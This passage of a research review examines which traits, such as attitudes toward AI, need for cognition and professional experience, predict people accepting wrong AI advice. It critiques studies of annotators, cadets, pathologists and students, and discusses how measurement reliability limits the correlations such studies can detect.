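The clearest link appears in a study of annotators, people paid to label or check data. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas numbers from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a number that supposedly came from an AI, and the annotator marked the number as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the numbers themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

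All the annotators checked the same ten tables. In the first three, half of them saw only correct figures and the other half saw only wrong ones. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those contained a wrong figure. Accepting a wrong figure is a commission error, which the researchers call undercorrection. Rejecting a correct figure is overcorrection.

A week earlier, some annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation on seven-point scales. Beck and colleagues sorted them into four groups by average score. The two groups with less favourable attitudes rejected more figures, including more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong figures. This link held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions.

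The paper describes attitude as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. This ranking gives little information about the size of the effect, which the paper shows only in graphs. Attitude scores are available for 1,230 annotators, enough for a correlation as small as 0.06 to be statistically significant.

The study also had no group that worked without the AI's figures, as the researchers acknowledge, and some of the undercorrections would have happened anyway. Annotators caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the mistakes that required them to understand the accounting rules. Someone who does not know the rules will miss such a mistake whatever they think of AI.

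The sceptics may have been more accurate partly because they rejected more figures, since more than half of the seven scored figures were wrong. The table below compares two invented annotators who are equally good at telling right figures from wrong ones (d′ is about 0.93 for both) and differ only in how willing they are to accept figures.

| | Favourable to AI | Sceptical of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures rejected | 60% | 70% |
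| Correct figures rejected | 25% | 34% |
| Accuracy when four of seven figures are wrong | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy when one figure in ten is wrong | 73.5% | 66.4% |

The sceptic is two points ahead with the mix of figures in this experiment, but seven points behind with an AI that is right nine times in ten. A shift in willingness to accept the AI's figures would lower one kind of error and raise the other, which fits the pattern Beck and colleagues describe. They emphasise undercorrection when discussing the regression, so the sceptics may also have judged the figures somewhat better. Calculating d′ for each attitude group would show whether they did.

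Adding a small task to each rejection produced a similar trade-off. The researchers randomly chose half of the annotators and required them to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These annotators rejected fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. The extra work could have this effect without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

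Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make annotators more suspicious of the next seven. They apparently got no feedback, so many of them may not have noticed the errors.

### The annotators without an attitude score

Over half of the annotators (1,554 of 2,784) have no attitude score. Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people and invited all of them to the annotation task, but only 39% completed it, so the researchers filled the remaining places with workers who had never seen the survey. Reluctance to answer questions about AI therefore cannot explain the missing scores.

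Who came back could still bias the result. If people who like AI returned out of interest, while those who dislike it returned only if they were unusually conscientious, the sceptics in the sample would catch more mistakes because they were careful, even if attitude had no effect. The researchers partly guarded against this by waiting a week and presenting the task as unrelated to the survey.

The unsurveyed annotators performed about as well as the surveyed annotators who liked AI most. If the two groups had the same mix of attitudes and were otherwise similar, the unsurveyed group should have performed near the middle of the surveyed range. Perhaps the unsurveyed annotators, who were recruited later, liked AI more. It is also possible that people who return for a second task are more careful than the average online worker. Beck and colleagues treat the unsurveyed group as typical of the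 annotators a company would hire, which would make the sceptics unusual, but the data can't show whether their scepticism is the reason.

This does not invalidate the finding, but the evidence on attitudes comes from 1,230 people who chose to return. The headline figure of 2,784 applies only to the randomised conditions.

### Liking AI and believing it superior

The six questions come from a scale in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* (Novotny, Weber and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on about 1,000 people in Germany and 3,100 in the US. The answers fitted a single dimension very well, so the scale gives each person a single score from unfavourable to favourable. Beck and colleagues call it "AI liking".

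Liking AI is different from believing that machines outperform people. A translator might dislike AI because she thinks it is more accurate than she is, while her neighbour might enjoy chatbots but never rely on one for a fact. The neighbour would score higher on a scale of liking, but the translator holds the belief that could lead her to follow wrong advice.

Researchers have mostly validated attitude scales against other opinions. Novotny and colleagues found that scores predicted how far people accepted particular uses of AI. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) tested the scale against people's comfort with seven types of AI application. *Can we assess attitudes toward AI with single items?* covers two German-speaking samples of 151 and 386 people and reports that every measure of attitude was associated with trusting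 ChatGPT. Liking and trust overlap, so a liking scale could plausibly predict reliance, but that does not make it a measure of superiority beliefs.

A favourable attitude may also be a proxy for experience with AI. Novotny and colleagues found that people with more favourable attitudes had higher digital competency, so poor computer skills probably do not explain why Beck's enthusiasts missed mistakes. But people who are at ease with computers have probably used AI more, found it right most of the time and learned to accept what it produces. Beck's regressions do not include experience with AI, so this explanation remains possible.

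### Knowledge, trust and switching answers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that measured both experience with AI and trust in it among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The fieldwork dates from 2022, so the findings on familiarity with AI come from people who had hardly used chatbots.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft in seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the source had finished its testing and training, and whether the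 recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of AI background. Knowledge was a score on two quiz questions, which only 25 people answered correctly. Familiarity was how much people had heard or read about AI. Experience covered programming and whether people recognised AI in applications they had used. They expected people with no background to avoid AI, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to use it about the right amount. They fitted curves to the share of participants who changed their answer after AI advice.

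| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

A questionnaire scale tied to AI background could show almost no correlation with reliance even if people in the middle of the scale relied on AI noticeably more than those at either end.

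The evidence for the decline at the right-hand end of the curve is weaker than the table suggests. The published coefficients for the background index put the peak at about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the fitted curve. The drop to 16% is the curve's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve predicts about 19%. The raw switching rates also rise and then fall, with an earlier peak, so the relationship probably bends in some way.

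The recommendations were right or wrong at random, however, so an increase in switching from 20% to 25% could mean more commission errors, more corrected mistakes or both. The appendix reports that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that those with more AI background were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, though only in this part of the sample.

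To measure trust, the researchers asked participants to rate seven statements about AI and added the ratings together. Six were about whether AI is exciting, has many benefits, is dangerous or is sinister, whether organisations use it unethically, and whether participants were interested in using it in daily life. Only one compared AI with people: "I think artificial intelligence, on balance, is more accurate than humans." About 46% agreed with it. Belief in AI's superiority therefore accounts for only a seventh of the trust score.

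Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with more positive attitudes to AI are more likely to follow it. Their graph of raw switching rates broadly supports this, but their regressions do not. When the model includes AI background, the coefficient for attitude is negative in all four versions, between −0.20 and −0.35, although only one is significant at the usual threshold. With a coefficient of −0.27, moving from the least to the most positive attitude would lower switching from 25% to about 20%. Unless the researchers scored the variable in reverse, more positive attitudes predicted slightly less switching among people with the same background. Trust and background correlated positively in this sample, so the rise in the graph may partly reflect familiarity with AI.

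### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, counts commission errors in the same task. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tested in 2025, with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The error analysis uses only the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

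The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 judgments (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The denominators seem to include rounds with right advice, because they roughly match the number of easier rounds in which each group received any AI advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

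Attitude did not predict these errors. The coefficient for the seven trust statements was 0.071 (standard error 0.116), apparently for a one-standard-deviation increase in trust. For someone who would otherwise follow wrong advice 18% of the time, that increase would raise the rate to about 19%, with a 95% interval from roughly 16% to 23%. For single judgments, this is a correlation of about 0.03, and at most about 0.11. The coefficient for AI background was almost the same size and also indistinguishable from zero. The model had no squared term, so it could not have shown the curve found in 2022.

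The comparison between cadets and the public more strongly suggests a link between belief in AI's superiority and commission errors. Cadets made fewer of these errors, although they liked AI more. The share who agreed that AI has many beneficial applications exceeded the share who disagreed by 88 points among cadets and by 73 among the public. But cadets disagreed by a margin of 7 points that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed by 27. The average trust scores barely reflect this difference, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public.

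This is what we would expect if belief in superiority mattered and liking did not, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had military training and took part three years later. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But they also start with the wrong answer more often, and wrong advice that matches their answer cannot make them switch. These two effects work against each other, which may be why practice scores did not predict errors in the regression.

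The cadets may just have been less willing to change their minds. Across right and wrong advice from both humans and AI, they switched about half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, citing their fewer commission errors, more cautious views of AI and greater readiness to switch when the source was described as well tested. If the cadets were merely unwilling to switch, they should also have rejected more correct AI advice than the public, but the two groups rejected it at about the same rate (44.4% and 45.1% of judgments). However, the researchers counted anyone who did not switch as rejecting correct advice, and the totals suggest that this includes people whose first answer already agreed with it. These rates therefore do not show whether the cadets' caution led them to ignore more good advice.

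A researcher could use the 2022 data to answer the question about superiority much more directly. About 9,000 people rated the statement on accuracy, and each had five easier rounds. On average, the AI advice was wrong in two in nine of these rounds, which gives roughly 10,000 judgments for testing whether agreement with the statement predicts commission errors, with practice accuracy and the other six statements held constant. One statement is a crude measure, but it may still be useful, because the single questions in the German-speaking samples correlated moderately to strongly with full attitude scales.

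### Pathologists who gave up correct estimates

The clearest count of errors comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each session they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

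To isolate automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it and the true value were on the same side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. They then counted the cases in which an expert's first estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was also wrong. There were 38 such cases among the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, with and without the countdown. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong, so the rate among cases where this error was possible must be higher.

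The AI may not have caused all 38 cases. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely, and an expert who sees an image again after two weeks may cross the 25% line without any advice. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, which would have measured how often this happens. In another 29 cases an expert moved from a wrong estimate to a right one with the AI, so at this threshold moves towards the AI's side were harmful slightly more often than helpful. The average distance from the true percentage still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

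The researchers did not test whether any personal factor predicted the errors themselves, and with only 38 errors across 28 people, there was little to predict. They instead analysed a reliance score from 0 to 1, which measured how far a person's second estimate had moved from the first towards the AI's. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up in professional experience (four categories, from under 5 years to over 15) and by 0.03 for each point of confidence in the unaided estimate. It rose by 0.08 for each point of confidence in the aided estimate, but people gave that rating after seeing the AI's answer, and agreeing with the AI may be what made them confident.

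Even the effect of experience is hard to interpret, because the score counts any change in an estimate as reliance on the AI. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. Less experienced experts probably give less consistent estimates, so they could score higher without paying the AI more attention.

If experience does reduce reliance on AI, a study that measures attitudes but not experience could mistake an effect of experience for an effect of attitudes. Younger pathologists have less experience and may well like AI more, so a questionnaire about AI could seem to predict who follows its wrong advice when the real difference was how many slides each person had read. Rosbach and colleagues did not ask what their experts thought of AI, and Beck and colleagues did not test how well their annotators could do the task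 without it.

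## Need for cognition compared with beliefs about machines

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys or avoids mental effort, such as checking a doubtful figure. It varies between people whatever they think of machines, and it is the main alternative to beliefs about machines as a predictor of who follows wrong advice.

### What the scale measures

The psychologists Cohen, Stotland and Wolfe described need for cognition in 1955, and John Cacioppo and Richard Petty built on their work in a scale published in 1982. Researchers usually use an 18-statement short form, about half the original length, and a newer version has only six statements. People rate how well each statement describes them, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" or the reverse-worded "Thinking is not my idea of fun". None of the statements mentions machines, so a high scorer could have any opinion of AI.

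*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes need for cognition as a stable trait and summarises research on advertising, health communication and web use in which high scorers looked for more information and processed it more deeply. If people weigh the effort of checking against the expected gain, the effort should deter someone less if they enjoy it. A doctor who likes working through a case should open the drug reference more often and absorb more of its contents. Need for cognition could therefore reduce both incomplete checking and looking at information without taking it in. It is less clear whether it would stop people from discounting contrary evidence they already know.

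Need for cognition is how much people say they enjoy hard thinking, which can differ from how well they do it. It is easy to confuse with two other measures, cognitive reflection and working memory. Cognitive reflection is a test of performance. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Working memory is how much information a person can hold in mind and use at once, for example when comparing an alert with a patient's dose, kidney function and other medicines.

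### Both predictors in the same 50 students

Few experiments measure need for cognition and a belief about machines in the same people and then count errors. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) is one that does. Fifty undergraduates on computing courses solved 14 Python programming problems in random order, each with a recommendation from an AI chatbot. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance. Eight were helpful, and six contained a mistake such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students could ask the chatbot follow-up questions.

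Over-reliance was the share of the six misleading recommendations that a student followed, and under-reliance was the share of the eight helpful ones that the student rejected. Appropriate reliance was the share of all recommendations that the student handled correctly. Students filled in questionnaires before and after the task. The table gives the correlations, and "ns" marks those that Pitts and colleagues report as not significant without giving a coefficient.

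| Measure | When | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Before | ns | −0.312 | 0.371 |
| General trust in AI | Before | ns | ns | ns |
| Concerns about trusting AI | Before | ns | ns | ns |
| AI literacy | Before | ns | ns | ns |
| Programming literacy | Before | ns | −0.439 | 0.370 |
| Confidence in own programming | Before | ns | −0.308 | 0.333 |
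| Trust in this chatbot | After | 0.441 | ns | −0.303 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot | After | 0.348 | ns | −0.292 |
| Own estimate of over-reliance | After | 0.355 | ns | ns |
| Careful decision-making | After | −0.265 (p = 0.063) | ns | 0.312 |

Neither need for cognition nor general trust in AI predicted who would follow the misleading recommendations. However, students who scored high on need for cognition rejected fewer helpful recommendations and made more correct decisions overall, while general trust was not significantly related to any outcome.

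With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, so "ns" covers everything from no relationship to a moderate one. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the missing coefficient for need for cognition, because a student's appropriate reliance depends entirely on the other two scores:

appropriate reliance = 1 − (8 × under-reliance + 6 × over-reliance) / 14

Need for cognition was linked to appropriate reliance more strongly than its link with under-reliance can explain, so the rest must come from a link with over-reliance. If the two kinds of error varied equally from student to student and were unrelated, the correlation between need for cognition and over-reliance would be about −0.20. If students who accepted more bad advice also accepted more good advice, it would be nearer to −0.10.

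A study of 50 people would miss a true correlation of −0.20 about seven times out of ten, and detecting it reliably would take about 190 people. The students who enjoyed thinking may therefore have followed slightly fewer misleading recommendations. We can't make a similar estimate for general trust because Pitts and colleagues report no coefficients for it.

We would expect a small negative correlation with both kinds of error if need for cognition helps people tell good advice from bad, which would move them towards Z in the earlier example of three people and 100 cases. But the study cannot separate enjoyment of thinking from skill. Its five need-for-cognition statements were about programming, such as understanding how code works and trying to find a solution before asking for help. Students who agree with these are probably better programmers, and need for cognition and programming literacy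 had almost identical correlations with appropriate reliance (0.371 and 0.370). Pitts and colleagues report no analysis that tests one while holding the other constant.

The study also tested ten questionnaires against three outcomes, making 30 tests. Under a strict correction for that many tests, only two correlations would clearly remain significant: programming literacy with under-reliance, and trust after the task with over-reliance.

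The study's measure of beliefs about machines is also limited. Its three statements on general trust covered whether AI is dependable, reliable for coding help and clear in its explanations. None compared AI with a human programmer or with the student, so the null result provides little evidence about people who think AI is better than they are.

Pitts and colleagues write that earlier research tends to find less over-reliance among people with a high need for cognition, and cite four works. One is Cacioppo and Petty's 1982 paper, which cannot have tested reliance on AI.

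### Why trust after the task is not a prediction

Trust in the chatbot after the task had the strongest correlation with over-reliance, at 0.441. It accounts for about 19% of the variation in over-reliance, although with 50 students the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.64. Because trust was measured after the task, the correlation doesn't show that trusting the chatbot led students to make more errors.

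The rating came too late to show this because, as with Skitka's students, behaviour may have shaped the opinion. A student who spots a missing parenthesis early will probably read the later recommendations more carefully, follow fewer misleading ones and rate the chatbot as less reliable, even if she initially trusted it as much as the others did.

Pitts and colleagues propose a "false-confidence loop", in which students who accept a suggestion become more satisfied, trust the chatbot more and look at the next suggestion less closely. This could well happen, but questionnaires given only before and after the task cannot show whether it does. The random order of the problems offers a better test. By chance, some students will have received several helpful recommendations at the start. If the loop exists, those students should have followed more of the later misleading ones than other students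 did.

Another solution is to ask about trust between decisions, as *Adjust for Trust* does, so that each rating comes before the behaviour it is meant to predict. But this still measures state trust, which could not identify anyone before they had used the system.

Even later trust does not always match behaviour. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students talked with an AI advisor that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and saw the correct answer after each conversation. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer in the last conversation, about a question they were unsure of.

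### Being argued out of an answer

Jones and colleagues also provide the largest recent test of need for cognition in this area. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Afterwards they could change their answers.

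In the first three experiments, undergraduates also completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. One of its ten parts measured need for cognition. The reported statistics imply that roughly 600 students took part. Students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded for each additional standard deviation in need for cognition. If about 70% of attempts succeed, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.08 for a single conversation.

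Need for cognition was the only one of the ten parts significantly linked to persuasion after a correction for multiple tests. The link was significant for how far students' confidence moved (p = 0.009) but narrowly missed significance for whether they switched to the advisor's answer (p = 0.054).

When the AI argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when it argued for the right one, so there was usually a false statement for a careful student to notice. Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the AI meant working through fluent, dense arguments, and that students with a low need for cognition may have been less willing to make the effort.

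Self-rated expertise did not protect students in the same way. Those who said they knew more about a subject were more accurate to begin with, but no harder to persuade (p = 0.40). Jones and colleagues conclude that a willingness to think carefully might help more than expertise. Their evidence about expertise is weak, because a student's rating of her own physics knowledge is a much cruder measure than a physics test.

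The main difficulty for this report is that the outcome combines right and wrong advice. The researchers controlled for whether the advisor was right, but they do not report the effect of need for cognition separately for true and false arguments. A student who does not change their mind when the AI is right also makes an error. High scorers may have been better at spotting bad arguments, as the results from the programming students hint, or they may have been more stubborn, like Y in the earlier example. Jones and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could find out which.

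Students also completed the questionnaire after the conversations. Someone who has just been talked out of several answers might feel less like a person who enjoys complex problems. This could inflate the link, though it is less of a concern than for trust in the chatbot because the statements are about the student's general habits.

Need for cognition seems slightly more useful as a predictor than the attitude scores from the aircraft study of cadets and the public, but that study's estimate was imprecise, and the studies used different tasks and outcomes. Jones and colleagues did not measure beliefs about machines before the task, so the two predictors cannot be compared directly within their study.

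The situation mattered much more than need for cognition. In the third experiment, students who saw the right answer after each conversation went on to follow a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Students who were right had an 82% chance of being talked out of their answer if they were 50% sure of it, and a 60% chance if they were 90% sure. By comparison, someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition was about eight percentage points less likely to be persuaded than someone one standard deviation below.

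### Who gains from being made to think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Designers of decision aids have borrowed the idea as "cognitive forcing functions", which *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes as interventions that slow people down so that they reason analytically.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 online participants, who had to replace an ingredient in meals to lower the carbohydrates. One design showed the suggestion only if participants asked for it, another showed it after they had made their own choice, and the third made them wait for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI simply showed its suggestion with an explanation. They also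 liked the designs less, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most.

The designs helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. This means that the trait affects how much a person gains from a particular interface, which is different from a correlation between the trait and errors. A pause gives people time to think, but those who dislike thinking may just wait for it to end. Need for cognition might therefore predict commission errors better when an aid prompts people to think than when it only displays an answer, and a study of one interface could not show this.

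*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reviews earlier work in which people with a high need for cognition also seem to benefit more when the AI gives an explanation without a recommendation. This design, too, leaves some of the thinking to the person.

*Enhancing decision quality through computer-based decision aids*, a study of online shoppers, reports that when shoppers had no decision aid, those with a higher need for cognition made better choices. This advantage shrank when the researchers provided an aid and disappeared when they promoted it. The aid helped people with a low to average need for cognition, while those with a high one gained little because they already chose well.

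The results are compatible because the shopping aid took over some of the thinking, while the forcing designs required more of it. An aid that does some of the thinking can bring everyone to a similar standard, at least while it is right. Equal overall performance may still hide a difference in commission errors. Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is wrong on ten. One person accepts all the advice and makes ten mistakes, all of them commission errors. Another rejects five of the wrong recommendations but also five of the right ones, and so makes ten mistakes too. A researcher who compared only their accuracy would conclude that need for cognition made no difference, although the first person followed twice as much wrong advice.

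People can also check because of what they believe about machines rather than because they enjoy thinking. In the chatbot study by Yazan and colleagues, some participants who always checked did so because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too difficult for the chatbot. A log of the pages they opened would not distinguish them from people who enjoy thinking. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher would have to measure need for cognition and trust in chatbots beforehand and then record the checking.

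### The Safety Report's claim about mental shortcuts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* states much more confidently that the human preference for mental shortcuts is "a strong predictor for automation bias". Neither of the two works it cites for this supports it as a claim about need for cognition. The statement would seem to settle the question in its favour because people with a low need for cognition are supposed to favour such shortcuts.

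In an experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer omission and commission errors. This effect of the situation does not show that people who prefer shortcuts make more errors. Skitka and her colleagues traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a failure to take information into account combined with a belief that the aid's judgement was superior. Their explanation of commission errors therefore gives a belief about machines at least as much weight as the avoidance of effort.

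The second work, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, explains earlier experiments with a theory in which personal factors are only one of the influences on attention.

The example that follows the claim, the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, does not test it either. The experiment's extra typing task shows that effort matters to people on average, but the researchers did not measure anyone's preference for shortcuts. The Safety Report also gives the full sample size for the finding about attitudes to AI, though that finding rests on fewer than half of the annotators.

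The statement is easier to defend as a claim about people in general. If everyone prefers shortcuts, that may well explain why automation bias exists, but a preference that everyone shares to the same degree cannot predict who will make the errors.

### Two comparisons from outside this research

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 238 people rated predictions about their own behaviour that supposedly came from an AI, from astrology or from a personality test. People who believed one source tended to believe the others. Those with more positive attitudes to AI found its predictions more valid and useful, while the researchers found no evidence that cognitive style made a difference. The study measured how convincing people found predictions about themselves, not whether they made decision errors, so its apparent support for beliefs about machines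 over thinking habits may not extend to automation bias. Participants also had no better source to check the predictions against, as a pilot has a gauge, so a tendency to check had little chance to help them. The result fits the general pattern in which opinions of machines predict other opinions of machines.

Researchers have also looked for people prone to automation bias without using questionnaires. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012) reports a study of 100 adults who made decisions in a simulated military command task with an imperfect automated aid. The dopamine beta hydroxylase gene affects the brain's balance between two chemical messengers, dopamine and noradrenaline. People with variants linked to lower activity of the gene's enzyme made more accurate decisions when the aid was wrong and checked its recommendations more often.

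The researchers suspect that the gene works through working memory. They had previously linked it to working memory and found that people with more working memory capacity used automation more effectively in a simulated air defence task. However, they could not test this explanation because they had no working memory scores for the 100 adults. Scientists have also struggled to replicate many findings that link single genes to behaviour in samples of this size.

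Unlike most of the questionnaire research, the study measured what people did when the advice was wrong. Its explanation also suggests a problem with measuring need for cognition. If people with more working memory find checking easier, they may come to enjoy it, and a questionnaire about enjoyment would then partly measure working memory. A study would have to measure working memory as well to claim an effect of need for cognition.

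The table lists the main results for need for cognition and the predictors to compare with it.

| Predictor | Study | Outcome | N | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition, before the task | Pitts and colleagues | Over-reliance | 50 | Not significant; roughly −0.1 to −0.2 by the estimate above |
| Need for cognition, before the task | Pitts and colleagues | Under-reliance | 50 | r = −0.312 |
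| General trust in AI, before the task | Pitts and colleagues | Over-reliance | 50 | Not significant, no coefficient given |
| Trust in the chatbot, after the task | Pitts and colleagues | Over-reliance | 50 | r = 0.441, not a prediction |
| Need for cognition, after the task | Jones and colleagues | Being persuaded by right or wrong arguments | About 600 | 3.9 points less likely per standard deviation |
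| Need for cognition | Buçinca and colleagues | Benefit from designs that make people think | 199 | Larger for high scorers |
| Cognitive style | *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* | Belief in predictions about oneself, not a decision error | 238 | No evidence of an effect |
| Attitude to AI | *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* | Belief in AI predictions about oneself, not a decision error | 238 | More positive attitude, more belief |
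| Variant of a dopamine-related gene | *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype* | Decisions when the aid was wrong | 100 | More accurate with the low-activity variants |

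## How much a questionnaire score can predict

Most of the correlations between people's beliefs about machines and their errors are small, and many are too small to tell apart from zero. The beliefs may hardly matter, but a belief that matters a good deal can also produce a small correlation if the measurements of it, or of the errors, are very noisy.

### Noise in the scale and in the error count

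Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and alpha is the usual estimate of it for a questionnaire. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and describes how noise shrinks a correlation:

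observed r = true r × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the outcome)

The true r is the correlation that perfect measurements would show, and unreliable scores shrink the observed correlation below it. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows this shrinkage in real data. The average correlation between pairs of tasks, calculated from repeated random subsets of the data, fell below its full value when the subsets were too small to give reliable scores.

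Suppose the true correlation between a belief and commission errors is 0.30, and the scale has a reliability of 0.64, the alpha for all-or-none thinking in the 2019 survey. Suppose also that each person sees only one wrong recommendation. Whether they follow it is a weak measure of their general tendency to make such errors, so assume this measure has a reliability of 0.10. The observed correlation would then be 0.30 × √(0.64 × 0.10), or about 0.08.

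Giving each person more chances to err makes the count more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a count over k failures of the aid, where ρ is the reliability of one failure:

reliability of k failures = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.10, a measure based on ten failures has a reliability of 1 / 1.9, or 0.53, and the observed correlation rises to about 0.17. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of failures. The last column shows the number of people a study would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

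| Aid failures per person | Reliability of the error count | Observed r | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1,360 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 338 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 257 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 165 |
| Error count without noise | 1.00 | 0.24 | 134 |

The true correlation of 0.30 and the single-failure reliability of 0.10 are illustrative assumptions. Manzey's life-support experiments gave most students one failure, Skitka's flight task had six of each kind, and the command task in the *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype* study had 40 wrong recommendations in 200 trials. Under these assumptions, raising the scale's reliability from 0.64 to 0.85 would lift the one-failure correlation only from 0.08 to 0.09. A researcher with a short scale and one failure per person should therefore add failures before improving the scale.

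Skitka's data suggest that a reliability of 0.10 may be too low, at least for commission errors within one session. If every student with ordinary training had the same 64% chance of following each wrong directive, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 errors. The standard deviations in her training groups were between 1.6 and 2.1, so the students did differ in how likely they were to follow a wrong directive. These figures imply a reliability of very roughly 0.15 to 0.4 for a single directive. At 0.3, the expected correlation would be 0.13 with one failure and 0.22 with ten, which is higher than at 0.10 but still small.

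Consistency within one session may overstate how reliable the measure is, because a student who is tired that afternoon is tired for all six directives. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 people do the same task twice, two weeks apart. In each of 153 rounds, participants bet on one of two colours after seeing a pie chart of the true odds and a video of a human adviser, who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The researchers compared the two sessions using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when people score the same both times. It was below 0.5 for how often people followed the advice and 0.61 for how often they made the better choice.

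Participants also followed more advice in the second session without becoming more accurate. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that temporary states such as mood and motivation explain much of the change, but they did not measure these. The adviser was a human whose honesty changed during the task, so people may use a decision aid more consistently than they followed this adviser. Still, 153 rounds did not give a stable score, and a belief scale that people fill in once can hardly predict the part of their behaviour that changes from one fortnight to the next.

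### Limits on adding more failures

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the added failures are equivalent to the first, but failures of a decision aid usually are not. Once people notice one, they trust and check the aid differently, as they did in the life-support task. To get ten failures per person, a researcher needs 1,000 cases with an aid that is right 99% of the time, but only 50 with one that is right 80% of the time. The less accurate aid, however, may put off the people whose high expectations the researcher wants to study.

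Cost matters as well. Ellis shows that researchers with a fixed budget get the most statistical power when they lengthen a test by the factor

k = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × b/c)

where b is the fixed cost per participant and c is the cost of the existing test. He derives this for comparisons between groups, but it holds approximately for small correlations too. Suppose that recruiting and instructing a person takes 20 minutes, and that each failure, together with the correct advice around it, takes five. With ρ at 0.10, k is √(9 × 4), or six failures per person. At that length, the study in the second row of the table would take about 280 hours of participants' time, against about 570 hours with one failure each and 600 with 40.

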